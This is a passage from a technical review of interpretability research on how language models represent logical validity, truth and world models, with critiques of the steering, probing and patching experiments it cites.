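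*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scored systems on both accuracy and content effect, using 960 syllogisms. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports a high content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B, but warns that the data and metrics may not reliably distinguish a real content effect from noise.

### How closely the two directions align

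To look for a cause inside the models, Bertolazzi and colleagues had each model classify arguments as valid or invalid and, in a separate task, single statements as true or false. For each task, they calculated a difference of means from the activations at the last token before the answer. They grouped the activations by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones because they wanted to know which arguments and statements the model treated as valid or true. Their "plausibility" direction is therefore a truth direction fitted to the model's own answers.

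They compared the directions in layers where steering (adding or subtracting one of these vectors) reversed more than 75 per cent of the answers on the vector's own task. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the validity and truth directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, they fitted directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was broader than another. Their cosines with the validity direction were between −0.17 and 0.13.

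In some late layers, steering with the truth direction also reversed most judgements of validity, and vice versa. Every model except Qwen3-4B had at least one layer where steering across tasks reversed over 75 per cent of answers. This is better evidence of a connection than the cosines, which Ying and colleagues showed can be misleading.

However, the directions may both represent acceptance rather than a shared concept of validity and truth. A model that answers "valid" or "true" is accepting what the prompt presents, and the activations come from just before it answers. The comparison tasks don't rule this out, because answering "harmless" or "broader" doesn't clearly mean accepting a claim. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would be a better comparison, because it also calls for acceptance or rejection but has little to do with truth or logic.

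Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the content effect was stronger where the directions were more closely aligned. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Part of this relationship may come from using the model's answers as labels. If all four kinds of argument are equally common, the accuracies in the table imply that 68 per cent of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had true conclusions, compared with 33 per cent of those it classified as invalid. A direction fitted to these answers would partly separate true conclusions from false ones even if the model represented validity apart from plausibility.

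The labels can't explain all of the alignment, because the alignment was about as strong when the models reasoned in writing and showed much less bias. But the same result means close alignment isn't enough to produce a large content effect.

### Reducing the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility. They computed the average activation across all the validity prompts and subtracted the average across all the truth prompts. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer while the model judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B, with almost no change in accuracy, and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

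They interpret this as disentangling the two concepts, but adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the differences between activations, so the validity and truth directions remain exactly as closely aligned at that layer. The vector may instead act like a stronger reminder of the task, making later layers respond more as they would to a question about validity.

Some earlier work suggests that models have partly separate mechanisms for processing logical form. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), by Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas, describes a three-stage mechanism for completing syllogisms. The model repeats information from the first premise, suppresses the term the two premises share, then moves the correct term to the output. This mechanism was still necessary when the terms had everyday meanings. However, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval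 2026 Task 11*, other attention heads could contaminate it with beliefs about the content.

A model's activations can also contain more information about validity than its answers do. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, stored a model's activations for syllogisms labelled valid or invalid. For each new argument, they found the most similar stored activations and used the majority label to decide which way to steer the model. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, and its content effect, on a somewhat different measure, fell from 17.5 to 4.0 percentage points. However, the stored and new arguments used the same logical schemes, so the method may have worked by matching each argument to a familiar pattern.

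Replacing the words with letters offers another way to remove content. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, paired ordinary syllogisms with versions such as "All X need Y". They trained small networks to predict an activation for the letter version from the activation for the ordinary one, then mixed the prediction into the model's activations. They scored six models with

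accuracy × (1 − gap)

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. The average score rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. The networks had seen only English, but scores also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

Maraia and colleagues see this as evidence of a logical structure shared across languages. But their training moved each prediction towards letter versions with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity, so the networks could learn to classify arguments as valid or invalid themselves. In English, all six steered models were more accurate on ordinary syllogisms than the unsteered models were on letter-only ones, which probably would not have happened if the networks had only removed content.

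### The same logic in different topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, looked for a geometric pattern that depends only on logical form. They used GPT-5 to write 30 derivations of 8 to 16 steps, with versions of each for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For each step, they averaged the last-layer activations over the step's tokens to get a point. They compared the points' positions, the changes from one point to the next, and the curvature of the path, defined as 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points.

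Looking at changes removes whatever stays constant throughout a derivation. If y_t = c + s_t, where c reflects the topic and language, then

y_t − y_(t−1) = s_t − s_(t−1)

and c disappears. The table shows the average similarity between derivations in Qwen3 0.6B, using cosines for position and change and correlations for curvature.

| What the derivations share | Position | Change | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
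| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Five other models, including Llama 3 8B, gave similar results. Language mattered most for position, but logical form mattered most for change and curvature. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps, the logical-form figures for change and curvature both fell to 0.02.

This rules out a pattern that depends only on topic or vocabulary, but not one that depends on how each step is worded. Two versions of a derivation may both have an "if" in the first step and a "not" in the fourth, and their corresponding sentences may have similar lengths. Shuffling disrupts these similarities along with the logic. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare valid derivations with invalid ones. A stronger test would make one step invalid while keeping its wording and length almost the same, and check whether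 the path changes.

Two other studies show how much format can affect such results. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive tasks perfectly, but differences in format fully explained their success. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) presents the same logical problems in different formats. Format accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variation in the final layer, and logical content for only 3.2 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that equivalent problems end up close together. The model could still represent logical form, however, since the two truth directions in Bürger and colleagues' work also accounted for a small part of the variation.

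### Nonsense words, unseen forms and longer derivations

A model that represents logical form should be able to judge arguments made of nonsense words, whose conclusions are neither plausible nor implausible. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, using arguments based on rules such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink". This rule implies that a cool desk is pink and that a desk that isn't pink isn't cool. It does not imply that a pink desk is cool or that a desk that isn't cool isn't pink.

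They searched for the smallest set of directions that would preserve the model's answers if they removed everything else from the activations at one layer. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, and μ is the average activation on neutral text, they replaced each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

The researchers used ordinary English words to learn two directions at layer 22 of Qwen and one at layer 21 of Gemma. With only these directions, average accuracy was still at least 96 per cent on nonsense words and on phrasings left out of the search. Removing just these directions lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance, but left factual knowledge, memory and arithmetic largely unaffected.

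The model had to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the directions might only have controlled which digit it gave. This seems to be true in the last layer Kean and Boix-Adsera tested in Qwen, where removing the directions ruined the model's answers to factual questions when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but not when they were labelled A and B. In the middle layers, removing the directions didn't affect its answers to the questions labelled 1 and 2. But the model had to choose between two answers to these questions, so the directions might still represent accepting or rejecting a claim. Most of the arguments had conclusions that were neither clearly plausible nor clearly implausible, so the experiment doesn't show whether plausibility affects these directions.

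Even with nonsense words, Gemma could have recognised the form of each argument and recalled whether that form was valid. The arguments used to find the directions and those used to test them had the same four forms, which logic textbooks discuss by name. Gemma's activations also clustered by form in a two-dimensional plot.

None of the studies of syllogisms held out argument forms. Bertolazzi and colleagues, for instance, deliberately included all 64 combinations of premises in both their fitting and test data. In 28 of the 37 combinations with no valid conclusion, both premises begin with "some" or both are negative, which is never true of the 27 combinations with a valid conclusion. A rule based only on these words would classify 55 of the 64 combinations (86 per cent) correctly. A good test would hold out forms that can't be classified this way, such as those of the whale arguments, where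 every statement begins with "all" and only the order of the terms determines validity.

The results on longer derivations are mixed. Valentino and colleagues applied steering vectors derived from syllogisms to ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6 to 56.4 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Kean and Boix-Adsera used their own version of the test, with chains of up to three steps about invented categories. Performance fell both when they removed the logic directions and when they kept only those directions, so multi-step deduction seems to rely on both these directions and others.

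In Kean and Boix-Adsera's first version of this test, the false statements always mentioned a category that was missing from the premises, so a model could answer every question correctly just by checking whether the word had appeared. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8 per cent on that version and 73.6 per cent after they fixed this flaw.

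## Telling a valid abstraction from a predictive regularity

A model that judges deductions by checking whether a word appeared in the premises has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the data seen but fails when conditions change. Neural networks often learn shortcuts because training rewards correct predictions regardless of what they are based on. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. Grass does predict cows in most photographs, so the classifier has found a real predictive regularity, but a valid abstraction would still distinguish cows from other animals when they are on sand.

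### Accuracy and invariance

Suppose a model has two features that bear on whether a statement is true. The first checks the statement against stored facts. Because those facts have gaps and errors, it is right only 80 per cent of the time, but that rate is the same on any set of statements. The second reflects how often people say such things. It agrees with the truth for 95 per cent of the training statements, but for only 10 per cent of a new set full of popular misconceptions. Half the statements in each set are true.

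| Feature | Agrees with truth in training | Agrees with truth in the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 80% | 80% |
| Popularity | 95% | 10% |

A method that minimises training errors will select popularity. Giving it both features doesn't help. If the two make their errors independently, a positive fact check multiplies the odds that a statement is true by 4 (0.8/0.2), and popularity multiplies them by 19 (0.95/0.05). Popularity therefore determines the result whenever the two disagree, so the best classifier built from both gives the same results as popularity alone and is right 10 per cent of the time on the new set.

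The invariance criterion judges a feature by whether its relation to the outcome stays the same. Let r(x) be the feature or representation that a model computes from an input x, let y be the outcome, and let an environment be a set of conditions from which data come. The criterion requires

P_e(y | r(x)) = P_e′(y | r(x))

for every pair of environments e and e′. The statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used a condition of this kind in 2016 to search for causes, since a causal relation should survive changes elsewhere in the system.

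Now suppose the training statements come from two equally large sources, and popularity agrees with truth for 97 per cent of one and 93 per cent of the other. Popularity is still the better predictor on the pooled data, but it fails the invariance criterion because a popular statement has a different chance of being true in each source. The fact check meets the criterion, since a statement that passes it has an 80 per cent chance of being true in both. If popularity instead agrees with truth for exactly 95 per cent of both sources, both features meet the criterion, and adding a hundred more sources with the same rate would give no reason to reject popularity. This is why von Klinski and colleagues' probe improved when they added answers that disobeyed instructions, and why adding more statements about cities would probably not have helped.

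The criterion can also reject the right feature. Suppose only 10 per cent of the statements in a set are true, so that 8 per cent of the set is true and passes the fact check, and 18 per cent is false and passes. Only 31 per cent of the statements that pass are then true, although the check works as well as before. For truth probes, it makes more sense to require that P_e(r(x) | y) stay constant, so that true statements have the same distribution of scores in every environment, and false statements do too. AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so the proportion of true statements doesn't affect it.

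### Does the direction stay parallel?

One can also look for constancy in the geometry itself. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use coloured shapes as their example. Let u_red be the difference between the average activations for red squares and red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. Their measure of abstraction is the cosine between the two. If a researcher fits a difference-of-means probe for shape to the red examples and applies it to the blue ones, placing the cut-off halfway between the blue averages, the error rate is approximately

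Φ(−(|u_blue| / 2σ) × cos(u_red, u_blue))

where σ is the spread of the blue scores around their class averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With |u_blue| / 2σ equal to 2, the error is about 2 per cent when the two differences are parallel, 16 per cent when their cosine is 0.5, 50 per cent when they are perpendicular and 98 per cent when they are opposite.

If we replace shape with truth and colour with negation, this becomes the case that Bürger and colleagues described, with a general truth direction t_G and a direction t_P that reverses under negation. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine is

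(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

Poulis and colleagues reported shares of variation for Llama-3.1-8B. If we treat those shares as squared lengths, the cosine is about −0.6 in layer 7, where their probe's scores reversed on negated statements, and near 0 in layer 12.

For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues prove that the cosine at the end of training is

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

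Here ν is the strength of the pattern that separates red squares and blue circles from the rest, divided by the strength of the pattern that separates squares from circles. ν_x is this ratio for the inputs, and ν_y is the ratio for the targets that the network learns to produce. If the target is simply the shape, ν_y is 0 and the cosine reaches 1. A language model's target is the next token, which depends on truth in different ways in different contexts, so there is little reason to expect the model's truth directions to become perfectly parallel.

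Parallel differences don't identify the concept either. If all the true statements are popular in both contexts, a popularity direction could have a cosine of 1.

### What a world model is

So far we have asked whether one score keeps its relation to one outcome. A domain such as a board game or a city has many facts that depend on one another, and a representation could get most of them right but lose the relations between them. A representation that keeps those relations is usually called a "world model", but people use the term loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition.

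Let W be the world and let w be one state it could be in. An observation o turns w into an input, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(o(w))) = φ(w)

for every w in W. In Li and colleagues' example, the world is a living room, the observation is a camera image, and the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. One can get there by simplifying the room itself, which is φ, or by taking the camera image, running the network and reading its activations, which is g. If the network has a world model, both routes lead to the same point on the plan. The plan leaves out the colour of the carpet but keeps the layout, which is what Li and colleagues mean by calling M a homomorphic image of the world.

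The requirement that g be simple does much of the work. It usually means that g must be linear, as in a linear probe. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a looser working definition, on which the representation need only be sufficient to reconstruct the state behind the data. But a list of moves is already sufficient to reconstruct a board for anyone willing to replay the game. Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out further trivial cases:

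- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before they call the geography in language models learned.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read M from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of reviews will contain information about sentiment, and nobody should be surprised.
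- It is causal if M determines some aspect of the output that varies. M needn't determine the whole output.

The definition concerns what happens inside the network. A program that looks up every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would predict the board perfectly, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. The definition is also weaker than it may sound, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for later work. A fuller notion of preserved structure would require actions to match too, so that applying a turn to the floor plan gives the same result as letting the robot turn and then redrawing the plan.

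A truth direction can satisfy the definition with an M that has only two values, true and false. A popularity direction can also satisfy it on any set of statements where popularity and truth agree. Whether a direction qualifies therefore depends on which states of the world W includes. Li and colleagues allow for a "local" world model, in which the equation holds for only part of W. A popularity direction is a local model of truth that fails on misconceptions.

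### A board inside Othello-GPT

Board games suit this kind of research because the true state is always known. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line, so one move can change many squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The 25-million-parameter model was given neither the rules nor the board, yet over 99 per cent of its predicted moves were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

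*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) quotes results from probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes had an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, but linear probes reached only 0.76 to 0.79. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues got better results from linear probes by classifying discs as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc then gives 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, so no single direction can identify black discs throughout a game. The first linear probes did badly because of the labels the researchers chose. When Nanda and colleagues changed activations along the new directions, the model's predicted moves changed too.

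Some of a probe's accuracy could still come from something simpler than a representation of the board. Apart from the four centre squares, any square that nobody has played on is empty, and a disc placed on the previous move can't have been flipped yet. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with summaries of the moves that never simulate a flip. The fullest summary records whether anyone has played on a square, and if so, who and how long ago. The comparison supports the claim of a world model most strongly when the labels are "mine" and "theirs".

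### Taxi rides and impossible streets

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

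The program fails only when someone looks many moves ahead. Vafa and colleagues base their tests on John Myhill and Anil Nerode's theorem about such systems. It implies that two states are different if and only if some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. A model with the right states should therefore pass two tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should accept it only after that one.

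Three transformers learned from turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. One was trained on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and the third on random walks. In the last column of the table, a random legal turn replaced the model's predicted turn 10 per cent of the time.

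| Training routes | Legal next turns | Accuracy of location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, all three models gave valid directions at least 96 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their activations over 90 per cent of the time. These results gave no indication that the first two models' performance would collapse after a few wrong turns.

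Othello-GPT showed the same contrast. The version trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97 per cent of games legally, and the championship version only 5 per cent. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes that human chess games also cover only a small, structured part of legal play. Random games and random walks vary which features occur together, as the invariance criterion requires, so a model can't rely on the habits of good players or taxi drivers.

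Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's driving directions. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they drew a second map from correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate. The second map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

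*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes this after examining the same model's activations. It reports that they contain a highly faithful map of Manhattan, and that interventions show the model uses this map to navigate. A map drawn from the model's outputs can't show whether the internal map is wrong or the model has lost track of its position on an accurate one. Random errors are also a poor imitation of losing track, because a model that has done so keeps giving directions that would make sense from somewhere else. The compression test is also harsh, because a pair of routes fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn to which the model assigns a very low probability after the other route. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent when the test checked only one turn ahead.

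So the case that the random-walk model has an incoherent map is weak. The reply is a much weaker defense of the two models trained on shortest routes, which also failed to distinguish different places.

### A planet's path and the force on it

The taxi tests measure how a model performs on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an inductive-bias test, which trains a model further on a very small new dataset and measures how it generalizes to other inputs. A model that uses some set of states to make predictions should also use those states to generalize from the new data.

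Take a walker on a line who starts at position 1 and steps right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. The researchers toss a coin for each position to give it a label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled sequences, and ask it to label the rest. They then toss the coins again and repeat the process many times. If the model relies on position, it should always give R and RRL the same label, and it should give R and RR different labels about half the time. With m_D for the function that the model learns from dataset D, the two measures are

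respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | different states)

both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

On the inductive-bias test, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. One with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello model was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63), which suggests that it retained enough of the board to find the legal moves and less of the rest. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both models to identify which player had more discs, the Othello model reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other 75.4 per cent. Training on the game had evidently left something that helps with new questions about the board, though the test didn't detect it.

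Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other things:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it worked from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses,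 positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues largely answered the objection that the transformer couldn't have inferred the masses. When a sun is much heavier than its planet, the planet's path is the same whatever the planet's mass, so a record of positions can't reveal that mass. The researchers gave the model two correct force values from each test system, which would fix the constant part of the formula, and repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. But a formula fitted to bad predictions partly describes their errors, so five strange formulas don't show that the model was following five laws.

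Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly on a small version of the test. They received a planet's whole path and ten force values, and had to fill in the other 440. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Newer models may do better.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Neighbouring intervals had unrelated vectors before training, and even after training, the best direction for reading a coordinate from the vectors had an R² of only 0.86. The model represented a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, it would be hard for the model to calculate a force that depends on distance.

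Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, what the models represented depended on how much of the past their context included.

| Positions visible to the model | Linear probes for the force (R²) | Linear probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
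|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, when it is given many positions, but to calculate a force when it is given only two.

Part of the second result may follow from the task. For small time steps of length Δt, the acceleration is approximately

(r_(t+1) − 2r_t + r_(t−1)) / Δt²

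where r_t is the planet's position at time t. A model that predicts the next position from the last two therefore already has what it needs to recover the components of the force by adding and subtracting. In Li and colleagues' terms, the force may be less emergent than it looks. Liu and colleagues also rely on probes, which leave open whether the model uses the force to make its prediction.

The models given more of the past made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. As with popularity and the fact check, the representation that is more accurate in training is less likely to hold in new conditions. Every path in the data is an ellipse around a single sun, so the ellipse also passes the invariance criterion on those data. With a second sun, the paths would no longer be ellipses, but Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian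 model to perform better in such unfamiliar cases, but this is still speculation.

### Is a patchwork good enough?

Someone could reply that every useful abstraction is a collection of local rules. Engineers design bridges with Newton's laws, which fail near the speed of light, and Kepler's ellipses still predict Mars's position next month very well. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. They also accept that a network may combine a world model with unreliable rules of thumb, as earlier work found in Othello-GPT. On this view, we should not expect a language model to have one representation of truth that works everywhere, because even physics does not offer anything that general.

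The objection is right about scope, since a representation can be a valid abstraction of chess without covering draughts. But patchworks differ in how well their pieces fit together. Each page of a road atlas covers a small area, the pages match where they overlap, and a grid shows which page to use. Newton's laws and relativity likewise agree at low speeds, and an engineer can tell from the speed which one is needed. The taxi models trained on shortest routes had neither this agreement nor a way to tell which piece to use. After two routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, a model could make different predictions about which turns were possible, and at least one had to be wrong because the streets were the same.

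If a language model has separate truth directions for geography and arithmetic, the two may or may not fit together. Statements that combine both subjects, such as "Paris is in France and 7 + 5 = 12", would help to tell which. If the directions fit together, a probe fitted only to single-subject statements should give a lower score when either half is false, whichever half comes first. Poulis and colleagues' probes passed a test on statements joined by "and", but both halves of each statement were about cities.

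Even if a patchwork of directions fits well, a user still has to decide which direction applies to a new kind of claim. Without known answers to check against, the user may not notice a wrong choice.

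## Whether the model uses the direction

A direction can match truth in every test and still have no effect on what the model does. If someone added a unit to a language model that was 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but connected it to nothing in the later layers, a probe could read truth from it perfectly and the model's outputs would not change. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add such a unit, which records the gender of a sentence's subject, to show how easily researchers can mistake unused information for part of a model's mechanism.

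Real models contain no unit that isolated, but a direction θ can have almost as little effect. Apart from normalisation, a later layer first multiplies the activation by a matrix W. If Wθ = 0, moving the activation along θ doesn't change the result. Researchers therefore test whether a direction matters by changing the activation along it while the model is running and checking whether the output changes.

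### Patching, steering and erasure

The table shows the three main ways to change an activation x. Here x_s is the activation at the same place when the model reads a different input, α sets the strength of the push, and v is a direction of length 1.

| Intervention | New activation | What follows if the output changes as predicted | Why it might not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | x_s | Something that differs between the two inputs affects the output through this layer and token | The model may get the same information from another token |
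| Steering | x + αθ | The output is sensitive to a push along θ | The model may not use θ, or the push may be too weak or in the wrong layer |
| Erasure | x − (vᵀx)v | The output normally depends on what the activation contains along v | The model may have a second copy, or later layers may make up for the loss |

Steering and erasure can also change the output by damaging the activation, so both need a comparison with random directions. None of the three methods shows what the direction represents.

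Marks and Tegmark used patching in 2023 to decide where to look for truth. Their prompt gave two statements about cities with the correct labels, then the statement that Chicago is in Canada, and left the model to supply "TRUE" or "FALSE". They first ran LLaMA-2-13B on a version with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored all its activations. Then they ran the Chicago version, replaced one activation with its Toronto counterpart, let the later layers continue from there, and recorded

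log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

Marks and Tegmark repeated this for each token and layer. Activations in three places mattered: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They supposed that the activations over the end of the statement stored whether it was true. But the patch copies everything that differs between the two inputs, including how closely the city and country are associated, so it locates the relevant information without identifying it.

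### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark then steered the middle group of activations along directions from their probes. They scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own scoring, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. With PD for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured the effect on false statements as

(PD of steered false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements).

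If PD is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.45 for false ones after steering, the result is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75, so steering has closed three-quarters of the gap. The table gives the results for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a subject none of the probes were fitted to.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, difference of means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression |
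|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the output. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the difference of means finds directions with a larger causal role.

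The difference of means may owe part of its advantage to the scaling, however. Its scaled vector is the whole difference δ between the average true and false activations, including any property that accompanied truth in the fitting data. For logistic regression with direction w, the scaled vector is only the part of δ that lies along w. The length of that part is |wᵀδ|/|w|, which can't be greater than the length of δ. The difference of means usually changes the activation more, so comparing vectors of equal length would have been fairer.

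### Small effects, and one in the wrong direction

Ying and colleagues ran a steering experiment with their general and specific truth directions in February 2026. They gave Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

when they added a fixed multiple of a direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while general directions changed it by −0.07. If a correct answer was three times as probable as the wrong one, changes of this size would make it 3.15 or 2.80 times as probable.

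Steering had almost no effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The changes were about +0.10 and −0.11 in the tenth of questions where the model was most confident of the correct answer. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less probable and left the probability of the correct one unchanged. Ying and colleagues accept that steering adjusted the model's confidence and did not reliably change its answers.

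Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between general and specific directions. The first is that the questions test factual knowledge, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. In support of this, steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than steering along the general one. The second is that a general direction is a combination of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. This can't by itself explain why steering along the general direction did harm, because a combination of helpful directions ought to help. The specific directions are also unlikely to be the components, because Ying and colleagues found them after removing the general directions, which should make the two sets perpendicular.

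Effects this small need to be compared with the effect of a random vector. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, made that comparison with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted a probe to correct and incorrect answers and added its direction at every token while Qwen2-7B wrote answers to 617 held-out questions. The model's error rate was 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52 per cent with the strongest push towards "correct". The error rate therefore varied by 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point for a random direction. Across six models, the variation with the probe's direction was between 2.8 and 10.0 points.

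This is good evidence that the output is sensitive to the direction. It is also some evidence that the direction doesn't just track popularity, because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often the popular ones, so a popularity direction would tend to raise the error rate. But even the strongest push corrected only about one error in fourteen.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction in five models, after which a probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They therefore describe the direction as necessary. The result shows only that it is necessary for detecting correct answers with a probe, which is nearly guaranteed because the method removes exactly the information that a linear probe could use. To show that the model needs the direction, they would have to erase it and measure the model's own answers.

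### Cones of directions

The same team found that probes in all 11 of their models worked best on activations reduced to between 2 and 8 dimensions. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. These results show how many dimensions help a probe with limited labels, which may not be the number the model uses.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that each affect a model's answers. A cone is the set of all vectors

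λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

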